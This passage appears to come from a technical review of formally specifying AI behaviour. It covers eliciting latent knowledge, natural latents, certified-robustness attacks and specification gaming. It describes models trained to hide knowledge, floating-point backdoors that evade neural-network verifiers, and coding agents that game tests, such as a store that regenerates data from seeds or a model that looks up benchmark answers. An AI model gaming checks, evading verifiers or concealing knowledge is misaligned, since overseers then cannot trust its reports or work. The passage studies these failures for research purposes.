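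Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising the simulator for how it works. The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the larger and stranger the predictor's model is, the longer the translation becomes, until imitating a person is simpler. They also tried a penalty for relying on what the predictor computes last, such as the finished video. A dishonest reporter can get round this too. Once a thief has rigged the camera, people will believe the diamond is safe, so the reporter can answer "yes" before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

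In these worst-case arguments, Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. The arguments therefore don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator, but a guarantee would have to rule out that possibility.

### Results since 2021

The problem is still open in 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and they call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An evaluator rewards the system for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the system can learn the pattern behind them, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes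 in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that selects systems only by performance may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels simple programs, all correctly. The labels fit two rules equally well, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". These rules give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

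The second theorem does not rule out every approach, because it covers only methods that do not favor one system over another when both perform equally well. Real training methods do favor some systems, even among equal performers, and researchers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system share the same variables, so their result holds even without an ontology mismatch. They ask what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable that matches nothing in the system's model, but leave the answer to later work.

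Experiments have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of language models to use a particular piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another AI model acted as an auditor and used various techniques to try to guess the secret. The most effective techniques didn't need access to the models' internal workings. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could check every guess. But this also meant that people could already put each secret into words, so the experiment doesn't test whether anybody can extract a concept that people lack.

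*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that a language model's internal activity can indicate whether a claim is true, even when the model's text is misleading. It proposes training a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This would work only if the model generalises correctly to the ideal evaluator, which nobody has. An internal signal may also track the truth only by coincidence. *MechELK* (2026) proposes a score for how much a signal causes a model's answers, which could filter out coincidental signals. But the score wouldn't rule out a human simulator, a model that answers according to its prediction of what people would believe, because that prediction does cause its answers.

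### Natural latents

A different approach is to ask which concepts two good models of the same world are bound to share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, who might be a person and an AI system. Each has a probability model of two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and uses latent variables of its own to explain them. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

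- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Everything the two have in common goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Either of two small, widely separated regions of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, at least very nearly, so the temperature satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide no information about those in the other.

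According to Theorem 1 in the paper, if Λ satisfies mediation and another latent variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The argument for the exact case is short. Redundancy means that Λ′ can be calculated from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, always with the same result. Mediation means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so the two results are independent too. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, because if one could take two values, the other would sometimes fail to match it. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

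Theorem 2 establishes when the first agent can be sure of a translation. Suppose that both agents make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second agent chose, if and only if the first agent's variable is natural. The "if" part follows from Theorem 1. For the "only if" part, the second agent could have used *X*₁ itself as its latent variable, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with *X*₂. A guaranteed translation must therefore work from *X*₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

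Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε bits and redundancy by at most δ bits, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Λ′. In their example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the more common result in the first batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so ε is 0. The same result is nearly always the more common one in the second batch too, so seeing only the second batch leaves an average of just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, which is δ. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

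Theorem 1 may be more useful than Theorem 2 for a safety specification, because it requires the predicate to satisfy only redundancy. Suppose two cameras photograph a stack of boxes from opposite sides, and either picture alone shows whether the stack is upright. Then *upright* satisfies redundancy, but not mediation, because the pictures also share other information, such as the colour of the boxes. If the robot's latent variables together account for everything the two pictures have in common, they determine whether the stack is upright, even if nobody taught the robot the word.

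The guarded diamond is a harder case. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the videos from two cameras and a thief has left a perfect fake, neither video determines whether the real diamond is there. Redundancy fails, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation in the situation where people most need one. People could instead choose two pieces of the stone as *X*₁ and *X*₂, since either piece would show whether the stone is diamond. But then people and the AI system would already have to agree on how to describe those pieces and what to expect of them.

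### Doubts about natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent need not exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity. They argue that people, AI systems and different neural networks share many concepts in practice, pointing out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. This is good evidence about ordinary objects, but weaker evidence about systems that predict much better than people do. Today's networks may also agree partly because they learn from the same human text and pictures.

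Proofs that networks learn matching representations also rely on narrow assumptions. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two simple linear networks with different sizes and training data learn the same representation up to a rotation. They add that the proof suggests at least six ways the representations can fail to match. Even a rotation matters to someone looking for a predicate, because what one network stores in a single number can be spread across many numbers in the other.

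Theorem 2 also requires the agents to make the same predictions about the two observables. Nearly the same predictions are not enough, because two agents whose predictions differ very little can have natural latents that differ by much more. Wentworth gave a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that *X*₂ adds nothing about Λ once *X*₁ is known, and vice versa. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, latents of this weaker kind are fairly easy to look for in data. The post was meant to prove that wherever one of them exists approximately, one of the stronger kind does too, but the forum version of *Natural Latents* now carries a note that this proof had a fatal flaw. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples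 in which the error from one step of the proof grows without limit, and reports numerical tests suggesting that the conclusion was true anyway. A new proof appeared in August 2026. Theorems 1 and 2 never depended on the flawed proof, but its failure is a reason to check such arguments by machine before building a safety case on them.

The theorems are more rigorous than the arguments connecting them to real concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, says that the literature has too few worked examples and is too vague about how the mathematics applies to them. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes that "approximately determined" means that little uncertainty remains on average, which may not imply other senses of the phrase. For a yes-or-no predicate, 0.12 bits of remaining uncertainty allows the best guess to be wrong up to 6% of the time, and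 those errors could all fall in rare, dangerous situations.

### Proofs that depend on a learned map

Suppose people train a map *m* that takes an AI system's internal state *z* and answers whether the predicate *harm* is true. They then prove that *m*(*z*) is "no" in every state the system can reach. So far this is a theorem about *m*. To conclude that the system never does harm, they need a further condition:

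*B*: whenever there is harm in the world, *m*(*z*) is "yes".

In Jackson and Zave's scheme, *B* is one of the domain assumptions *K*, like the assumption that the robot's scanner never reports more than the true distance, so the proof is conditional on *B*. *B* permits false alarms, which may make the system less useful but don't allow any harm.

*B* can hold only if harm makes some difference to *z*. If two situations produce the same *z* and only one of them involves harm, *m* gives the same answer in both, and training *m* can't change that. The same limit applied to robot states with identical labels. Theorem 1 on natural latents could support this part of *B*, because it gives conditions under which a system's latent variables must determine a human concept. Someone would still have to show that the system meets those conditions.

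*m* must also read the difference correctly, but Theorem 1 shows only that a correct map exists, not which one it is. Identifiability theorems, which state when data are enough to recover the hidden variables behind them, could narrow down the choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, study this question for hidden variables that change continuously and randomly and that people see only through an unknown distortion, using data from several environments in which the randomness differs. Such a theorem would support *B* for a system that met its assumptions. But Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats factor analysis, an old statistical method, as a minimal version of a network that learns representations, and even in this much simpler model the data don't fully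 determine the values of the hidden factors.

Other work assumes *B*. De Blanc's method assumes that states with a similar structure have a similar meaning. Xie and colleagues put a trained stop-sign detector inside a specification and assume that it finds stop signs. Specifications for vision networks that use learned concept predicates make a similar assumption, as does the level of specification that relies on neural components in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. These assumptions don't make the proofs wrong, but the proofs give no evidence for *B*. Good answers in training are only weak evidence for it, because by Friedl and colleagues' second theorem a human simulator can give all the same answers.

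The remaining option is to test *m*. If people try it on 3,000 independent cases of harm and it catches all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of that kind. Experiments with planted secrets can provide test cases with known answers. Cases of harm that people would normally fail to notice are much harder to collect, and those are the cases where *m* is most needed. Even if *m* has a low error rate, a search for high-scoring plans can make failure likely, as with the planner that always picked the fastest plan that passed its check.

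Test results also go out of date. Further training can change how the system represents the world, as learning nuclear physics did for the diamond maker, and *m* may then read the wrong part of *z*. People therefore have to establish *B* again after every update, even if they haven't changed the specification.

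## Experiments on image classifiers with proved robustness

A formal predicate for "harm" is hard to check against what people mean by the word, because test cases are scarce and people disagree about them. The check is much easier for handwritten digits. Researchers can alter a picture of a digit, ask forty people what they see, and compare the answers with what has been proved about the neural network that labels the picture.

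### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness. Somebody who knows how a network works can often change its label for a picture by altering the pixels so slightly that people notice nothing. An obvious requirement is that two pictures that look the same to a person should get the same label. But nobody can write "looks the same to a person" as a formula about pixels, so researchers use a distance instead. In a greyscale picture, each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A robustness certificate for a picture *x* is a guarantee that

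for every picture *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*),

where *f* is the network. Other certificates limit the straight-line distance between the pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

A verifier can produce a certificate by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny classifier looks at two pixels, *a* and *b*, and answers "stroke" if 2*a* − *b* is positive. For a picture with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.8. If each pixel may change by 0.1, *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5, so the score lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The score is always positive, which proves that the label can't change. If each pixel may change by 0.3, the score could fall to −0.1, and the picture gets no certificate. For a real network, the verifier repeats this calculation through every layer.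 The calculated ranges tend to become wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to certify a picture that is robust.

Randomised smoothing, which works for much larger networks, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a wide margin, a theorem gives a radius within which it must stay the winner:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

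σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, alters each number by about 0.012, or three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee is probabilistic because the method estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies.

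Neither method shows that the label is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way.

### Digits that changed within the certified distance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the distance matches human judgement, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. One network in the study had a certified accuracy of 87% for ε = 0.4, which was impressive at the time.

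A limit of 0.4 per pixel allows large changes. A white stroke can fade to 0.6, and a black background can brighten to 0.4. At 0.5, no classifier could meet the requirement for pictures of two different digits, because a uniform mid-grey picture is within 0.5 of both and would need both labels.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to look for small changes that turn a picture of one digit into another digit. For each original picture, it takes training pictures of a different digit, rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to six pixels, and slants and resizes them to find the closest match. It then changes the value of each pixel in the original, by no more than the limit, to bring it closer to the match. A second version may change pixels by any amount but tries to change as few as possible. It changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average in its successful pictures. One of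 the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new digit.

| Permitted change | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Few pixels, any amount | Program | 55% |
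| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

The human judges were reliable. They all gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two.

On the 100 pictures that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the certified network gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly as its certificate guaranteed. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered pictures, it agreed with the people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. These figures are what one would expect from a network that almost never changes its answer, since the people changed theirs for 37% of the program-altered pictures and 88% of the hand-altered ones.

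Tramèr and colleagues found no mistake in the proof. The network met its specification, which required it to keep labelling an image a 3 even after changes had turned the image into a 5.

Training for robustness seems to have made this worse. Among the program's alterations of up to 0.3 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with them on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. The samples are small, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a series of networks with larger and larger limits. Even a limit below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable than an ordinary one to the alterations the researchers had made.

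A network can score well on the test set despite this because the digits in MNIST are tidy. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that a picture shows an 8, at least in MNIST. Nearly all the pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 hardly affects that count. A network can therefore learn clues that are accurate on the test set and very stable but have little to do with how people read digits. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped by making such clues less useful, but networks trained that way to resist large changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

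### Why a better distance is hard to find

Perhaps the researchers who wrote the specification simply chose a poor distance. Tramèr and colleagues' Lemma 4 shows how hard it would be to choose a perfect one. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, whenever *x* and *x*₁ belong to the same class and *x*₂ belongs to another,

dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂).

According to the lemma, building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with an aligned distance can classify digits perfectly by storing one labelled picture of each digit and giving any new picture the label of the closest one. For example, a new picture of a 7 is closer to the stored 7 than to any other stored digit. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two pictures to 0 if they get the same label and 1 if they don't.

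To make the distance match human judgement exactly, researchers have to define "3" or "stop sign". Robustness was appealing as a specification because it seemed to avoid that problem, and anyone who could solve it would have little need for the network.

A useful certificate requires only that people would give every picture within ε of the original the same label, and a small enough ε ensures this for any clear picture. But a small ε leaves out most of the pictures that look the same to people. For example, turning a digit by a few degrees can change many pixels from black to white, but nobody would mistake it for another digit.

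### Altered pictures that receive certificates

An attacker can exploit the pictures that a small ε leaves out. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes changes to images that still looked natural despite being much larger than the certified distance. The program searches for a change that makes the network give a wrong label with high confidence, and it penalises changes that are rough, shift the overall colour balance, or affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting change looks rather like a soft shadow falling across the photograph. In one example, a network labelled a black swan as a hook.

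The altered picture also gets its own certificate. For a network that uses randomised smoothing, the program looks for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, and the formula for *R* then gives a large radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the wrongly labelled pictures had larger certified radii on average than unaltered ones at all four noise levels. With σ = 0.5, the average was 0.65 for the wrongly labelled pictures and 0.47 for the unaltered ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the wrongly labelled pictures had the larger average radius only at the lowest noise level.

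The attack also worked against networks certified using interval arithmetic. When certificates covered changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a group of small networks issued certificates with correct labels for about 28% of ordinary pictures and with wrong labels for about 33% of the altered ones.

These certificates are true but misleading. Each guarantees that pictures near the altered picture get the same label as it does. The certificate doesn't cover the original photograph, which is too far from the altered picture. Ghiasi and colleagues make the same point and advise against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

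Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, showed that an attacker doesn't need such large changes. Their program alters only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the network, and follows the outlines of objects. For one photograph with a certified radius of 0.40, the older attack made a change of size 13.3 and obtained a certified radius of 1.14 for a wrong label. The new attack obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4. Against a group of three networks that vote together, the new attack succeeded almost every time at the lowest noise level, while the older one succeeded about 40% of the time. When people were asked which attack produced the more natural picture, they chose the new one 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. Both pictures had been altered, so this result doesn't establish how often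 people would notice that a photograph had been changed.

Tramèr's and Ghiasi's pictures show that the distance between two images can be small even when people tell them apart, and large even when people would call them the same.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A certificate usually describes a network that calculates with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only even numbers just above that, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

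Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this rounding to find counterexamples to certificates. They dimmed a picture until a verifier could only just prove it robust, took the nearby picture that came closest to changing the label, and made random changes to it of less than a millionth. In 82 of 320 tests, they found a picture within the certified distance that the running network labelled differently. They hadn't tampered with these networks, but they had chosen pictures at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Unlike Tramèr's and Ghiasi's examples, these pictures show that the certificate is false for the network as it runs.

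More careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so they correctly bound the result that a network would give with real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this isn't enough. The result also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers up. Let ω be 16,777,216 and consider the sum

1 + 1 + ω − ω.

In the 32-bit format, adding these numbers from left to right gives 2. Starting with ω gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If a verifier calculates with ranges from left to right, no rounding occurs, so it concludes that the answer is exactly 2, which is correct for real numbers but wrong for a computer that starts with ω.

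Szász and colleagues prove that the problem is general. A verifier's ranges contain the running network's output if both follow the same order of operations, but if the network may use any order, some order and some input make the output fall outside the ranges. Obvious remedies, such as always adding the numbers from largest to smallest, don't reliably find the worst case, and the researchers suspect that finding it is computationally intractable in general. A verifier that calculated with perfect precision wouldn't help either, because the running network doesn't calculate that way.

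To exploit this, they took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added a few neurons that compute sums like the one above. If the sum differs from its value during verification, the neurons trigger a hidden behaviour that makes the network mislabel pictures, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. One modified network worked in 64-bit arithmetic but failed in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's behaviour depended on the order of addition. With the same software library on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 98.11% when it received pictures ten at a time and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

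The researchers tested eight well-known verifiers on these networks, using the first 100 test digits. Every verifier detected the easiest of the order-based backdoors, and four detected a harder one. None reliably detected the precision-based backdoor or the hardest order-based one, although that last backdoor didn't switch on in any of the eight set-ups the researchers tried.

Rounding is unlikely to make a well-behaved network get everything wrong by accident. The danger is greater when somebody downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to check it, because the stranger can exploit the order of addition, which the verifier doesn't model. A company that controls its own computers could fix the precision and the order of operations and use a verifier that follows both exactly. It could also use a network that calculates with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places,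 where rounding is easier to bound. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that solves the problem when the order of operations varies from run to run.

### Specifications in human concepts

Better arithmetic would make certificates accurate, but they would still be about distances between pixels. Several groups have tried to specify networks in terms that people use. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle. CAISAR can state properties that involve several networks, while Vehicle lets engineers define their own predicates and reuse them. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends Vehicle so that engineers can export a network's specification to the proof software they prefer and use it in a proof about a whole system, such as a car. These languages make it easier to state complicated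 properties of a network, but somebody still has to supply a predicate for "wheel" or "pedestrian".

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, get such predicates from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers and a sentence into another such list, and the two lists point in similar directions if the sentence describes the picture. Their language, Con_spec, has a predicate that compares two concepts. For example, an engineer can write

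if the network predicts "truck", then *wheels* > *ears*,

which means that wheels are more strongly present in the picture than ears.

To check such a sentence, the researchers proceed as follows.

1. They write several captions for each concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's lists of numbers for them. The average gives a direction that stands for the concept.
2. They take the network they want to verify, which also turns each picture into 512 numbers before choosing a label, and fit a linear formula that translates its numbers into CLIP's.
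3. They choose a region of the network's numbers, for example by taking the lowest and highest value of each number over all the pictures that the network labels "truck".
4. They ask a solver for a point in that region where the network predicts "truck" but *ears* is at least as strong as *wheels*. If none exists, they have proved the sentence for the region.

The fourth step takes only seconds because the solver works with the network's last layer and the linear formula instead of millions of pixel combinations. The researchers prove that this gives the same answer as checking the whole network on the pictures that lead to the region.

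The researchers tried the method on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes with an accuracy of about 97%. In large regions, the solver usually found violations. Many of these may be meaningless, because a region defined by lowest and highest values contains combinations of numbers that no real photograph produces. Nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic photographs exactly, so the researchers also tried smaller regions. The violations shrank, and they disappeared in two of the eleven regions for trucks, though each of those two regions contained only a single point.

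### What guarantees the grounding

Mangal and colleagues say that their proofs are sound only with respect to the meaning that CLIP gives the predicates. To check this meaning, they listed the concepts that usually go with each class and those that don't, which gave 522 comparisons such as *wheels* > *wings* for trucks. They counted how often each comparison held on test photographs. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons that involved *text*.

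This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test can expose a bad grounding but can't distinguish a detector of wheels from a detector of trucks. A map that ignored wheels but recognised trucks, and reported "wheels" for every truck, would pass all the comparisons for trucks, including those on photographs in which the wheels aren't visible.

The translation in the second step causes another difficulty. Once the researchers read concepts from the network's own numbers, *wheels* > *ears* is a statement about how the network represents the photograph. If the network represents something else as a truck, the specification can still hold. The researchers report a similar case in which the network classified a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it received the photograph directly, but when the researchers translated the network's numbers into CLIP's, CLIP's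 classifier also labelled it a ship. Researchers can therefore use such a specification to check whether a network's label fits its own representation, but not whether the representation fits the photograph.

Later work still uses the concepts, but mostly without trying to prove properties of pictures. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses Con_spec's predicates for statistical analysis, to locate faults and to monitor a network while it runs. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) object that CLIP may confuse terms for things that look similar, such as "circle" and "octagon". They propose using labelled pictures to train a small detector for each concept on the network's internal activations, then searching for pictures that break rules such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". A broken rule might mean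 that the network missed a stop sign, or only that the detector wrongly reported red, so a person still has to check the picture. Dankworth and Schwalbe's paper is a short proposal, and they present its practical benefits as hypotheses.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) deliberately leaves perception out of the guarantee. An AI model looks at a medical image and writes a report with findings and conclusions. Software translates the findings into logical form, and a solver checks whether the conclusions follow from them under a fixed set of medical rules, which another AI model drafted and clinicians corrected. This can catch a diagnosis that the findings don't support. But if the model overlooks a tumour and the findings don't mention it, the report can still pass.

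The grounding in all these systems rests on test data or human review, as it did for Xie and colleagues' stop-sign detector.

### From small pictures to larger systems

Researchers still verify robustness more often than any other property, according to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Verifiers can determine exactly whether a network built from piecewise-linear functions is robust, but they often use approximations to save time. Size is the main obstacle. Vo and colleagues write that methods which always find a counterexample if one exists work only for small datasets and simple networks. Randomised smoothing works on ImageNet, but its guarantee is probabilistic and is stated in terms of distance from the input.

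The field has also only recently settled what some of its specifications mean. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that researchers designed VNN-LIB, the standard language for such specifications, with robustness in mind. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version had no precise syntax or semantics and relied on a network file format whose meaning was informal and kept changing. The new version has a formal definition, so two verifiers given the same specification can at least check the same property.

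The percentages from the digit experiments don't apply to other systems. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had made networks resist large changes. Their limit of 0.4 is about thirteen times the 8/255 that researchers used for colour photographs, and a smaller limit means an attacker can change an image much less. A small change may still sometimes be enough to alter what an image appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

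Lemma 4 holds for images of any size and for inputs other than images. A certificate for a language model might guarantee the same answer to any two prompts that differ by at most one word, even if that word is "not", which can reverse a prompt's meaning. The arithmetic results probably carry over too, because larger networks split their sums among more processors, so the order of addition can vary in more ways.

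The digit experiments could reveal a bad predicate because people almost always agreed on the right answer. Researchers needed only forty volunteers and an image editor to find that "within 0.4 per pixel" didn't mean "the same digit". To test a predicate such as "harm", they would need people who agree about the cases and a way to show them the consequences of a system's actions. Without these, a bad predicate could go unnoticed for much longer.

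## Experiments on AI agents and on specifications written by AI

Researchers can also discover a bad predicate by training an AI system to satisfy it and watching what the system does. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm learning to stack one Lego brick on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate steps. In one version, the reward was 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack. "Grasped" meant that the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the researchers assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it.

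While the researchers were still designing the rewards, a robot arm learned to flip the brick over instead of grasping it. The program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, which DeepMind (2020) identifies as the bottom face. Flipping the brick put that face on top, and because the reward had no variable for which way up the brick was, the arm could collect it without holding anything.

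DeepMind calls this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a specification in a way that defeats its purpose. It had collected about 60 examples by 2020. Another arm in the same project held on to its brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the reward for grasping before it received the one for stacking. The fault there was in the timing of the rewards, not in the predicates. Both failures are easy to see on video, but failures inside a large program are much harder to see.

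### A database that regenerated its data

A key-value store is a database that keeps a value, such as a customer's address, under a key, such as the customer's number. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such stores from scratch. The agents received a description of the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. They then revised their program repeatedly to make it faster, and each version had to pass a set of correctness tests.

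After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that calculates each value from the key and a seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it, so every answer was right and the program passed.

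The speed-up came from saving memory. In a typical set-up, the store must hold 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, but may use only 8 GB of memory, so it keeps much of the data on a slower disk. Storing a 16-byte seed in place of each value takes only 4 GB. But 16-byte seeds can represent at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values, so this store couldn't preserve arbitrary data from a real customer.

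Krentsel and colleagues find both a requirement gap and a model gap in this case. The requirements didn't state that the store must preserve arbitrary data, and the model of its environment contained only predictable data. An earlier paper by Liu and colleagues, which shares several authors with theirs, classes the case as an exploit of the test data, separate from exploits that violate an unwritten requirement. The sample requirements in Liu and colleagues' paper include a rule that reading a key returns the last value written to it. If the rule covers all possible values, the requirement was adequate and the only gap was in the model, but if it covers only the values in the expected workload, the agent's store obeyed it.

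A proof would have depended on the same choice. Someone could have proved the rule for just the values that YCSB generates, but anyone who tried to prove it for every 100-byte value would have failed and probably found the trick.

Liu and colleagues closed this gap by adding a random tag to the values in each run. Across four runs they recorded nine exploits. In one, the store kept a single bit per key and made up the values on request, which made it 37 times faster. An AI auditor periodically checked the code for exploits but missed two of the nine. One of those two gave a wrong answer only three times in 675 million reads, and ten audits failed to find it.

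Some omissions led to bad designs. An agent with a memory budget of 8 GB built a store that used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the start of the test. Any engineer would have left some memory free, but the specification didn't require it. Once the researchers added a field for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free. Another store discarded data in a situation that a comment in its code described as extremely rare. Liu and colleagues think that tests may never catch this last kind of failure and that some form of verification is probably necessary.

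### How often agents exploit a scoring rule

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measured how far test results can mislead. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a file parser to a complete operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could run as often as it liked. These tests checked one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group the results. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would. The specification required these combinations to work, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

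Every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Scores on the hidden tests were much lower, by 43 to 48 percentage points for the agent Claude Code. The gap was wider for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points when it had more than 25,000, which means that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. In one extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

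Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tries to build a database and makes mistakes in how the features interact would produce the same result. Weaker models had larger differences, which fits honest mistakes at least as well as reward hacking. The experiment is good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of AI-written programs, but it doesn't establish how often agents exploit those tests.

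Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems whose original repairs are often available online or in the project's history. In 63% of the successful attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model had looked up the repair instead of working it out. The benchmark checks whether the repaired program passes its tests, and has no variable for where the repair came from. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the score of Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

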